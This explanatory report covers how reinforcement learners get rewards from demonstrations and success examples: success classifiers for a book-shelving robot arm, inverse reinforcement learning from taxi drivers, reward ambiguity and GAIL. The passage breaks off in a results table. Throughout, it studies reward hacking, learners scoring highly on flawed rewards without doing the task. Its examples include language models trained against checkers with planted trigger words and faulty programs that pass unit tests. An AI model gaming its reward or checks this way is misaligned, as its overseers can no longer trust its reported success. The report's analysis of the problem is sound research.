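# Learning rewards from demonstrations and examples of success, and how learners exploit them

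## Three ways to tell a learner what is wanted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. The reward should be high when the program does what people want and low when it does not, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write such a reward down. Reward learning instead trains a second program to compute the reward from recordings of someone doing the task or pictures of the finished result.

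A learned reward is an approximation, and training favours whatever behaviour scores well under it, which sometimes has little to do with the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward exploitation, and have found it in robots, video-game agents and language models.

### States, actions, return

At each time step, the learner is in some state, which for a robot arm may be just the current camera image. It takes an action, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The state then changes and the learner receives a reward. Training alters the policy, which is the learner's rule for choosing actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each state.

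Training does not maximise the reward of a single step. It maximises the return, which adds up the rewards to come. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, use the standard form, in which r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E stands for the average over everything that chance might do:

R = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps late counts for about 37% of an immediate one, so a policy that reaches a reward quickly can score higher than one that reaches the same reward slowly. The rewards r are the only part of the formula that refers to the task, so people have to use them to specify what they want from the learner.

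### A book and a shelf

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a real robot arm to put a book it was holding into any free slot on a shelf. This task has no single correct final position.

A person could write a rule that gives a reward of 1 if the book stands in a slot and 0 otherwise. The rule fits on one line, but it depends on the positions of books and gaps, and the robot has only pixels. Somebody must build a vision system that extracts those positions or attach sensors to the objects. Singh and colleagues list earlier projects that used thermal cameras to follow fluids, motion-capture rigs, and accelerometers on doors. A new task usually requires new instruments. Lin and colleagues point out that for rope or cloth, one would have to instrument every part of the object. The author of the rule also has to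 decide in advance whether cases such as a book lying flat on top of the others count, and a rule can reward outcomes that its author never pictured.

A person can demonstrate a task without programming, by moving a robot arm by hand or steering it remotely while the system records the states and actions. This takes time and some skill, since robot arms are awkward to steer. Singh and colleagues object that a demonstration shows how to do the task, when the appeal of reinforcement learning was that the machine would discover this for itself. The recordings also don't show which features of the demonstration mattered. If the demonstrator always tilted a book before sliding it into place, the tilt may be essential or just a habit.

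A success example is a picture of the book standing in a slot, with no information about how it got there. The person only has to recognise success, which is often much easier than defining it in code. This saves less labour than it seems to, because somebody still has to get the robot to the goal, although the route can be clumsy since the learner never has to copy it. For *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the experimenters steered the robot through each task and clicked a button when it had succeeded. Images taken at the click were labelled as successes and the rest as failures. *PAKT* (2026), a robot-training method whose tasks include pressing a memory module into its socket, collected about 1,500 success images and 3,000 failure images per task in much the same way.

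### From pictures to a reward

The usual way to turn such pictures into a reward is to train a classifier, a program that here takes an image and estimates the probability p that it shows a success. Training adjusts the classifier until its estimates agree with people's labels. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, sets the reward to the logarithm of p, as do Singh and colleagues. A state with p = 0.99 then gets a reward of about −0.01, one with p = 0.5 gets −0.69, and one with p = 0.01 gets −4.6. Because p often rises gradually as the arm nears the goal, the reward can guide the learner before it has ever succeeded.

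A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a failure it scores as a success, such as a book leaning against the front of the shelf. A false negative is a success it rejects, perhaps because the light has changed.

Lin and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives. A false positive rewards the policy for returning to a state where it has accomplished nothing. A false negative withholds the reward from one real success, but the policy can still learn from the successes that are rewarded. They tested this by randomly flipping correct rewards on a task in which an arm had to reach a point in space. The arm learned even when they turned a very large share of its positive rewards into negative ones. When they flipped negative rewards into positive ones, performance dropped sharply as the rate rose. These errors were random, so there was no particular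 mistake that the arm could learn to repeat. The false positives probably hurt as much as they did because a reaching task has far more failing states than successful ones, so even at a modest error rate, false rewards far outnumber genuine ones.

### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

Engineers normally check a classifier on a test set, which contains labelled images from the same source as the training images but not used in training. The result estimates how often the classifier errs on images of that kind.

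A policy in training produces images unlike those the classifier learned from. Each update makes high-scoring states more frequent, whether or not the score is right, so errors in the policy's favour become more common. Trial and error also leads to situations that nobody photographed. The book might end up sideways on top of the row, or so close to the camera that it hides the gap, and the classifier has no basis for its output there. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives distribution shift. The shift usually has an outside cause, such as a hospital buying a new scanner, but here training itself causes the shift and pushes it towards high scores.

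Singh and colleagues conclude that a classifier trained in advance is safe only if its failure examples cover the entire state space, which is impossible with camera images. *PAKT* partly addresses this by deliberately including photographs of near misses, such as half-inserted modules and contact at the wrong slot.

The same worry applies to the automatic checkers that reward language models for correct answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the errors such checkers make and found that almost every published error rate was measured on a fixed set of outputs. One checker in their review, which worked without a reference answer, caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. That measurement did not come from reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi treat the same decline as a hypothesis for checkers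 that have a reference answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends measuring a checker's error rates again whenever the system producing the answers changes, which in reinforcement learning happens at every update.

### Ten successes among ten thousand outcomes

The problem is worse when successes are rare, even for a classifier that looks excellent. Suppose the arm can produce 10,000 different outcomes, 10 of which are real successes. The classifier accepts all 10, but it also accepts 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100 failures.

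| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Failures | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 110 | 9,890 | 10,000 |

The classifier misjudges 100 of 10,000 outcomes, so it is 99% accurate. But 100 of the 110 outcomes it accepts, or about 91%, are failures. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.1% to bring that share down to a half, and to near 0.01%, or one mistake in all 10,000 outcomes, to bring it down to a tenth.

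The problem would not show up on an ordinary test set. On one with 1,500 successes and 3,000 failures, as in the *PAKT* data, a classifier with the error rates above would accept all the successes and 30 of the failures, so 98% of what it accepted would be genuine. Only the proportion of successes differs between the two calculations.

A policy trained against this reward needs to reach only one of the 110 accepted outcomes, and trial and error will tend to settle on the easiest. If ease has nothing to do with whether an outcome is a real success, the easiest of the 110 is a failure with probability 100/110, again about 91%. For many tasks the odds are worse, because false positives are easier to reach than real successes. Leaning a book against a shelf, for example, takes less precision than sliding it into a gap. The odds can also be better, because a policy that starts out nearly able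 to do the task may reach a real success long before it meets any of the classifier's mistakes. So the argument assumes that real successes are no easier for the starting policy to reach than false positives.

A plain search, with no training, already shows the effect of selection. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write short programs until one passed a set of unit tests, which automatically check a program's output. They then ran the accepted programs through a much more thorough set. Extra attempts find more programs that pass, but they cannot make a passing program more likely to be correct. Weaker models had a larger share of faulty programs among those accepted, as the table suggests, because they write fewer correct programs alongside the faulty ones. When the experimenters added a penalty for each faulty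 program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Training goes further than search, because a policy rewarded for a faulty program becomes more likely to write another like it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, come close to testing the assumption about the starting policy. They trained small language models on sums with several decimal numbers, using a correct checker to which they had added errors. Random errors slowed learning but left the final result about the same. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, a model trained with the correct checker ended at 85.6% correct, compared with 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

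The difference came from the behaviour that accompanied each word. Answers that opened with "Certainly" mostly went on to do the arithmetic properly, while answers containing "python" had imitation code followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage, which is how far answers containing the trigger lie, on average, above or below the typical answer to the same question, by the true standard. They then tried many short phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start of training ruined the model if their conditional advantage was negative and held it at a mediocre level if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly faded before the model could exploit them.

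For the shelf, this means that the 100 false positives are not equally dangerous. One that an untrained arm often reaches by accident is a serious threat, while one that requires an elaborate and otherwise useless manoeuvre may never matter. The number of false positives doesn't determine the outcome either. In another run, the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one. When the experimenters limited these false positives to one side, the checker made fewer errors at the start of training, but the model ended up worse, apparently because the reward now pushed all its estimates in one direction. The experiments used small models on a single arithmetic task, with errors planted by hand, so the pattern is better established than any of the numbers.

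### Exploited rewards and rewards too weak to learn from

In this report, exploiting a reward means earning high reward without doing the intended task. Textbooks on reinforcement learning use "exploitation" differently, to mean choosing the action that has earned the most reward so far, as opposed to exploration, which means trying actions whose results are still uncertain. Every learner has to do some of both, and neither is a fault. Exploration is often how a learner first finds a false positive, an outcome that is wrongly rewarded as a success.

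Training runs can also fail without the learner exploiting the reward. In simulation, Singh and colleagues trained a robot arm with a perfectly accurate reward, given only on success, so there were no false positives to exploit. On two of their three tasks, opening a door and picking up a ball, most runs still failed because the arm succeeded too rarely to learn what earned the reward.

Noise can have the same result. If errors are random, with a false-positive rate of ρ⁺ and a false-negative rate of ρ⁻, a wrong answer receives an average reward of ρ⁺ and a right answer receives 1 − ρ⁻. The learner can learn only from the difference, 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which is zero if half of all rewards are flipped. Gupta and Joshi discuss a language model that seemed to collapse under this condition, and they classify the case as a failure to learn.

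Distinguishing a policy that exploits its reward from a reward that is too weak to learn from requires a ground-truth reward, a separate measurement of real success such as the simulator's own record. When a policy exploits its reward, the learned reward rises while the ground truth stalls or falls. When the reward is too weak, neither improves. Exploitation can also make the reward too weak. When Egashira and colleagues had their checker accept answers that were merely close, nearly every answer earned full reward by about step 50. Their training method compares the rewards of several answers to the same question, so when those rewards were equal, it had no signal to learn from.

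A stricter classifier has fewer false positives, but it also rewards the learner less often. Lin and colleagues used the strictest possible reward, given only when the camera image matches a goal image exactly. This reward has no false positives, but with a real camera the learner would almost never receive it. They made it usable by relabelling, in which the training procedure takes an image the arm reached during an attempt and afterwards treats it as if it had been the goal. This works when a single image can define the goal, which is not the case when a book may go into any free slot.

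## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward from drivers' demonstrations

Success examples are not enough when it matters how a task is done. Two taxi drivers can reach the same address, one on main roads and the other by cutting through a car park, and a photograph of the taxi at the kerb would look the same either way. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations, here recordings of whole trips, to infer a reward that would explain the driver's behaviour. A policy can then be trained on that reward as if a person had written it. The main difficulty is that many rewards explain the same driving equally well.

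### Rewards that make the driver's choices optimal

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked which rewards make a demonstrator's policy optimal, meaning that no other policy earns a higher return.

Suppose a taxi is always in one of two places, a rank or a depot, and at each step the driver picks where to be next. This driver always picks the rank. Let V be the return from starting in a place and then behaving as the driver does:

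V(rank) = R(rank) + γ V(rank)

V(depot) = R(depot) + γ V(rank)

Picking the rank is optimal if V(rank) ≥ V(depot), which here means R(rank) ≥ R(depot). Rewards of 5 for the rank and 1 for the depot satisfy this condition, as do 1 and 0.99, or 0 and 0.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, gives the general condition for any finite number of states:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

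R lists the reward of every state. P₁ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrator's action, Pₐ is the same table for an alternative action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives V for every state. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ compares the average value of the states the two actions lead to, and the demonstrator's action must do at least as well as every alternative in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition from the rule that an optimal policy always takes an action with the highest expected return.

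If the reward is zero everywhere, so is V, and the condition holds because both actions lead to the same value. Every policy, including the driver's, is optimal under this reward, so the reward explains the data but gives a learner no guidance. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that earlier papers often make the same point with a constant reward.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* therefore uses heuristics to choose one reward from the many that fit. One heuristic is to maximise the margin by which the demonstrated action beats the next-best action, within a cap on the size of the rewards. Another is to penalise large rewards, which tends to make the reward zero in most states. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a sum under a list of inequalities, finds the answer efficiently. In the taxi example, the margin heuristic excludes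 the zero reward and pushes R(rank) and R(depot) apart. The heuristics determine the size of that gap, because the driver's behaviour fits a gap of 0.01 as well as a gap of 10.

### Matching the driver without recovering the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004) considered highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver has to balance keeping a safe following distance, maintaining a reasonable speed, staying in lane and many other goals. The two researchers could drive competently, but they doubted they could write down how much each goal should count.

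They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing the current state. One feature might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_k φ_k(s)

People choose the k features φ in advance, while the weights w are unknown. For each policy π, Abbeel and Ng then define its feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of the features over a run:

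μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]

The policy's return is w · μ(π), the sum of the totals after each is multiplied by its weight. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return, whatever the weights are. A learner can do as well as the expert by matching the expert's feature expectations, even if it never learns the expert's weights.

The algorithm works in rounds:

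1. Start with a random policy and measure its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a vector length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is no larger than a small tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights.
5. Measure the new policy's feature expectations and go back to step 2.

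In an example with one feature, the share of time a car spends in the right lane, the expert scores 60% and the random first policy 20%. The first weight rewards the right lane, so the next policy never leaves it and scores 100%. A positive weight now favours the second policy and a negative weight favours the first, so no weight favours the expert over both, and the algorithm stops. A driver who chooses between the two policies by coin toss before each trip averages 60%, like the expert. A passenger would easily tell this driver from the expert, but any reward that depends only on this feature gives them the same average reward.

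In general, the algorithm returns a set of policies. Either a person inspects them and picks one, or the algorithm mixes them so that the feature expectations come within ε of the expert's. For the mixed policy, the guarantee takes one line:

|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

The line holds for any weights of length at most 1, so it holds for the expert's true weights. Abbeel and Ng also proved that the algorithm always stops, after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. To have the guarantee with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to record this many demonstrations:

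m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

For 15 features, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, the formula gives a worst case of about 19,000 demonstrations, but the algorithm usually needs far fewer. On a simulated grid where only a few regions carried a reward, it performed close to the expert after a handful of demonstrations. A method that copied the expert's action in states the expert had visited, and acted at random elsewhere, needed many more. A learned reward helps because it also covers states the expert never visited, although its values there may be wrong.

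The guarantee also requires the features to include everything the expert cares about. If the true reward depends on something else, the learner's loss can grow in proportion to the size of the missing part. The guarantee covers only the policies that match the expert, and doesn't ensure that a different learner can safely optimize the weights from any round. In the lane example, the first weights produced a car that never left the right lane.

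Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights in step 2 as a classifier that separates the expert from all the learner's policies so far. Later methods extend this idea by training a discriminator and using its output as the reward.

### Two minutes of driving

For their main experiment, Abbeel and Ng built a simulator in which a car drove at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The car could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. The 15 features recorded which of these five positions it was in and the distance to the closest car in its lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and a person then chose one of the resulting policies.

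Abbeel and Ng reported that the learned driving resembled the demonstration in every style. The table gives their collision figures, which are roughly the share of time spent hitting another car.

| Style demonstrated | Demonstrator | Learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
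| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

The signs of the weights mostly make sense. The driver in the last row had no wish to crash and merely stayed in the middle lane whatever was in front, but the algorithm gave collisions a small positive weight. The recorded features were not enough to distinguish a side effect the driver put up with from something the driver wanted. The error hardly mattered in this simulator because the middle-lane weight of 0.8126 dominated the rest. If the car could also choose its speed, a policy trained on the same weights might speed up to hit more traffic.

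Abbeel and Ng could not report how well the learned policies did on the true reward, because nobody had written that reward down. Their comparison shows only that the policies matched the drivers' demonstrations on the chosen features.

### Probabilities for routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that matching feature expectations determines neither a unique reward nor a unique policy. Many mixtures of policies have the same feature averages, as the coin-tossing driver shows. Real drivers are also inconsistent, and when someone takes different routes on different days, there may be no useful reward that makes every trip optimal.

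They replaced the optimal driver with a probabilistic one. Many ways of assigning probabilities to routes match the drivers' average features. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the match allows. Where each action has a predictable outcome, as on a road map, the result is a short formula:

P(route) = exp(reward of the route) / Z

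Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all available routes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a route about 2.72 times as likely.

The learner adjusts the weights to make the recorded trips as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment, is a simple subtraction:

gradient = feature counts in the demonstrations − feature counts the model expects

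If the recorded drivers covered more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. Learning stops when the recorded and predicted totals match for every feature. On a map with predictable roads, the search cannot get stuck in a local optimum. Listing every route would take far too long, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often the model predicts a car on each road.

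Suppose a driver takes a short road on 8 of 10 trips and a long road on the other 2. Set the long road's reward to 0 and call the short road's reward θ. At θ = 0 the model expects 5 short trips in 10, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and θ rises. At θ = 1 the model expects about 7.3, and the gradient has shrunk to 0.07. Learning stops when the model expects exactly 8:

exp(θ) / 1 = 8/2 = 4, so θ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

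The data determine only this difference, so rewards of 101.39 and 100 would fit them equally well. If the driver had taken the short road on all 10 trips, the gradient would never reach zero and θ would grow without limit, unless training also penalised large weights.

The model of the driver predicts the long road on a fifth of trips, but a policy that maximises the inferred reward never takes it. The policy may be an improvement if the driver's two long trips were mistakes. But the driver may have taken the long road both times to avoid a school that was letting out on the short road. If no feature records the time of day, this caution is modelled as noise, and the policy drives past the school even when children are leaving. Ziebart and colleagues still hoped to add features for the time of day, including ones for roads that drivers avoid only during rush hour.

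### The Pittsburgh taxis

To test the method, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map had over 300,000 road segments. They split the recordings into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, and trained on a fifth of the rest. That left 7,403 trips for testing. The reward had 22 features, which counted the miles on each kind of road and the number of each kind of turn.

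Given the start and end of a test trip, the method predicted a most likely route that shared, on average, 78.79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.38% for a simple estimate of the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the route on 52.98% of trips, compared with 43.12% for the fastest-route estimate and 50.75% for the best competing method that learned from the drivers. So the taxi drivers' preferences involved more than estimated travel time. The advantage over the best competitor was much smaller, though Ziebart and colleagues found it statistically significant.

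That competing model assigned probabilities one turn at a time, which can distort the inferred preferences. Suppose there are three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. A turn-by-turn model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so it gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the other two. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. The maximum-entropy model also assigned nearly three times as much probability to the drivers' actual routes, as a geometric mean over trips.

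All of these results concern prediction. Nobody in the experiment trained a policy to maximize the learned reward, so the results don't show how well the reward would have worked as a training objective.

### A road nobody could have taken

Suppose the city opens its first tunnel after the recordings end. A new "tunnel" feature has a count of zero in the demonstrations. The model's expected count is also zero, because no route on the old map goes through a tunnel. The gradient for the feature's weight is therefore 0 − 0, so training never moves the weight from its starting value.

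If the software starts the weight at zero, the tunnel ties with the long road and a policy ignores it. If it draws the weight at random from between −2 and 2, the weight has about a 15% chance of exceeding 1.39. The policy then sends every trip through the tunnel, although the weight has nothing to do with the driver. The ten recorded trips would be the same whether the driver loved the tunnel or refused to enter it.

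A driver's avoidance of a route is evidence about the reward only if the route was available. If the tunnel had been open during the recordings, the model would have predicted some trips through it, the driver would have made none, and the gradient would have lowered the tunnel's weight.

This can happen without anyone adding a feature when the reward is a neural network instead of a weighted sum, because the network outputs a reward for every state, including states unlike any in the demonstrations. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the leading maximum-entropy methods learn rewards that fit the demonstrations too closely and give poor guidance in states the demonstrations do not cover. A policy reaches many such states during training, for the same reasons that make success classifiers unreliable.

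### Rewards that no demonstration can separate

Even unlimited recordings would leave some rewards indistinguishable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which ones for several models of the demonstrator.

One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which researchers knew from earlier work on ordinary rewards. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

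R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose one junction has a potential of 10 and every other place has 0. A car gains 10γ when it arrives at the junction and loses 10 when it leaves one step later, which cancels the gain once the loss is discounted by γ. Along any route, these added rewards cancel except for the potential of the starting point, which is the same for all routes from there, so the best policy doesn't change. But someone who inspected the learned reward would see a large bonus for reaching the junction and might wrongly conclude that the driver liked being there.

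Potential shaping is harmless for a policy, even in a new city, provided that the discount factor stays the same. A second source of ambiguity can lead to a bad policy when the environment changes. Suppose a bridge has a traffic light that is green half the time, and the driver's true reward for crossing is −1 on green and −3 on red. A learned reward of −5 on green and +1 on red has the same average, −2, so it predicts the same choices, because the driver must decide whether to take the bridge before seeing the light. If the light then sticks on red, the true reward for crossing falls to −3 while the learned reward rises to +1, and a policy trained on the learned reward will go out of its way to cross the bridge.

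Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment than in the old one, then for any average value you choose, some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly gives the action that value. The proof depends on rewards that vary with an action's outcome. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

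Demonstrations from a driver who always acts optimally show which action is best but little about how much better it is, and they leave the reward almost unconstrained in places the driver never visits. If a driver errs at random, but less often when a mistake would lose more reward, the demonstrations also show how much better one action is than another. The value 1.39, for instance, came from the two trips on the long road.

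This ambiguity need not matter if the learner works in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data they studied determine an optimal policy there, even when they don't determine the reward. But people usually want a learned reward so that they can use it elsewhere. Rewards that explain the same behaviour can lead to different policies in a new setting, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes a criterion for choosing among those policies.

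### A wrong model of the driver

The examples so far have assumed that the learner understands how the driver makes decisions. Suppose that on 7 of the 10 trips the driver was following a navigation device that always picks the short road, and the learner doesn't know this. The driver made a real choice on only 3 trips, taking the short road once and the long road twice. The difference in reward estimated from those 3 trips is ln(1/2), or about −0.69, instead of 1.39, which suggests that the driver prefers the long road. More trips with the device would make the learner more confident in the wrong answer, that the driver prefers the short road.

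Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine an extreme form of this problem. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward can explain it given a suitable planner. A driver who takes the short road may like it and choose sensibly, or may hate it and have a planner that always picks the worst option. The driver may also want nothing and have a planner that produces the same routes whatever the reward.

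Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the last two, even though they look contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a few instructions, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanation with no preferences is among the simplest, because it only has to store the behaviour, while a realistic explanation also has to describe human biases. They call parts of this argument semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

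Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's rewards or planners that observation alone can't justify. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions, and they grant that existing methods work well on many well-specified problems. One widely shared assumption, that people mostly choose what they prefer, rules out both the perverse driver and the driver who wants nothing. But it is too vague for the navigation device, because most drivers are neither perverse nor perfectly rational, and the learner has to know which of their choices to trust.

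Some mistakes about the driver do little harm. Suppose the learner assumes the randomness in the maximum-entropy formula, but the driver is really twice as sensitive to differences in reward. The true difference in reward between the roads is then 0.69, not the 1.39 the learner infers, but the short road is still better. The error matters if someone adds a hand-written penalty of 1 for a toll on the short road. The policy will still take the short road and pay the toll, even though the long road now has the higher true reward.

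Skalse and Abate looked for general rules about which errors a method can tolerate. Their result, summarised in AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), is a set of necessary and sufficient conditions for each standard model of a demonstrator. A researcher can use these conditions to check whether a suspected error, such as the wrong level of randomness, would change the inferred reward in a way that matters. The conditions don't provide a correct model of the driver, and in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate consider the true relationship between human preferences and behaviour too complex for any simple model to capture fully.

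### What more evidence can settle

A second city can resolve the ambiguity about the bridge. In the first city, the light was green half the time and the driver's choices implied an average reward of −2. Suppose that in the second city a similar light is green a quarter of the time, and that the driver's choices imply an average of −2.5. If g and r are the rewards for green and red, then:

g/2 + r/2 = −2

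g/4 + 3r/4 = −2.5

The only solution is g = −1 and r = −3, which is the true reward. More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to an added constant. Their proof assumes that the demonstrators' choices are random in a specific way, close to that of the maximum-entropy model.

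The reply that more evidence will settle the matter is therefore largely correct for reward ambiguity alone, but the kind of evidence matters. Skalse and colleagues showed that combining two sources always helps if each resolves some ambiguity that the other leaves. They also observed that most sources within a single environment leave much the same ambiguity. The learner will therefore often learn more from data from a second city than from another kind of data from the first, such as the driver's comparisons of pairs of trips. A reward written by hand can also be a source, if the learner treats it as evidence of what its author wanted.

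New environments also have to contain the features whose weights are uncertain. Demonstrations from fifty cities without a tunnel leave the tunnel's weight at its starting value. A prior can help, for example by pulling every weight towards zero unless the data push it away. This would stop a random starting value from sending cars into the tunnel. But setting the weight to zero means guessing that the driver doesn't care about tunnels. A cautious designer would give a tunnel that floods a strongly negative weight instead, but would have to know about the flooding.

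Observing a driver in more environments helps least when the learner's model of the driver is wrong. A driver who minimizes a reversed reward behaves exactly like one who maximizes the original reward, so data from more cities can't distinguish them. The navigation device is a more ordinary problem, but the driver also takes it to every city. A learner could correct for it if the recordings showed when the device was on, or if someone asked the driver.

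## Adversarial imitation: a discriminator as the reward

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has to solve a complete reinforcement-learning problem each time it changes the weights, and it can match only the features that people have chosen. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why a learner should infer the demonstrator's reward at all if it only has to behave like the demonstrator. GAIL trains a discriminator, a neural network that tells the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's, and rewards the policy for behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. The discriminator and the policy both keep training, so the reward changes as the policy does. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a classifier that detects its fakes.

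### The loop

Suppose a robot arm has to learn to shelve a book from recordings of a person steering it. The discriminator takes a state and an action and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the recordings. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, so that D rises on the demonstrator's pairs and falls on the policy's.
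3. Give each of the policy's pairs a reward of −log(1 − D).
4. Adjust the policy slightly to increase its return, then go back to step 1.

Ho and Ermon label the two sources the other way round, but the reward is the same. The reward is about 0.11 at D = 0.1, 0.69 at D = 0.5 and 2.30 at D = 0.9. An untrained arm flails, so the discriminator can easily tell its movements from the demonstrator's. Movements that look slightly more like the recordings get a slightly higher reward, and as the arm improves, the discriminator has to rely on finer differences. Ho and Ermon limit how far each update can move the policy, because a reward estimated from a few runs is noisy.

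### The best possible discriminator

Take one state-action pair. Let p_E be the share of the demonstrator's steps that it makes up and p_π its share of the policy's steps, with later steps counting for less because of the discount. Training the discriminator pushes D towards the value that maximises

p_E log D + p_π log(1 − D)

The slope of this expression is p_E/D − p_π/(1 − D), which is zero when

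D = p_E / (p_E + p_π)

If a certain turn of the wrist makes up 6% of the demonstrator's steps and 2% of the policy's, the best D is 0.75 and the reward for the turn is 1.39. If the policy's share rises to 6%, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0.69. At 18%, the reward is only 0.29. A pair that never appears in the recordings, such as letting go of the book while it leans against the front of the shelf, has a best D of 0 and a reward of 0.

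When the policy matches the demonstrator exactly, D is 1/2 for everything they both do, and every step earns a reward of 0.69. For anything neither of them does, the formula gives 0/0, and the network's output is left over from earlier training. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore consider the finished discriminator unsuitable as a reward. A new arm trained on it would earn as much for hovering above the table as for pushing the book into place, if the demonstrator had done both. A copy saved halfway through training would be little better, since its scores depend on the policy's mistakes at the time.

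Ho and Ermon were trying to imitate the demonstrator, not to recover a reward. They proved that if the discriminator is the best possible in every round, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its own behaviour and the demonstrator's. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical. A perfect match under GAIL therefore means behaving exactly like the demonstrator, whereas the coin-tossing driver of the previous section matched the expert's average time in the right lane without driving like the expert.

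### Imitation from a few recordings

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. The demonstrators were policies they had trained on each simulator's true reward, so they could score the imitators on that reward too. Each recording supplied about 50 state-action pairs. They compared GAIL with methods including behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly to copy the recorded action in each recorded state, and a method that matched average features with a weighted-sum reward like Abbeel and Ng's.

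| Task and number of recordings | Demonstrator | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (two-legged runner), 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
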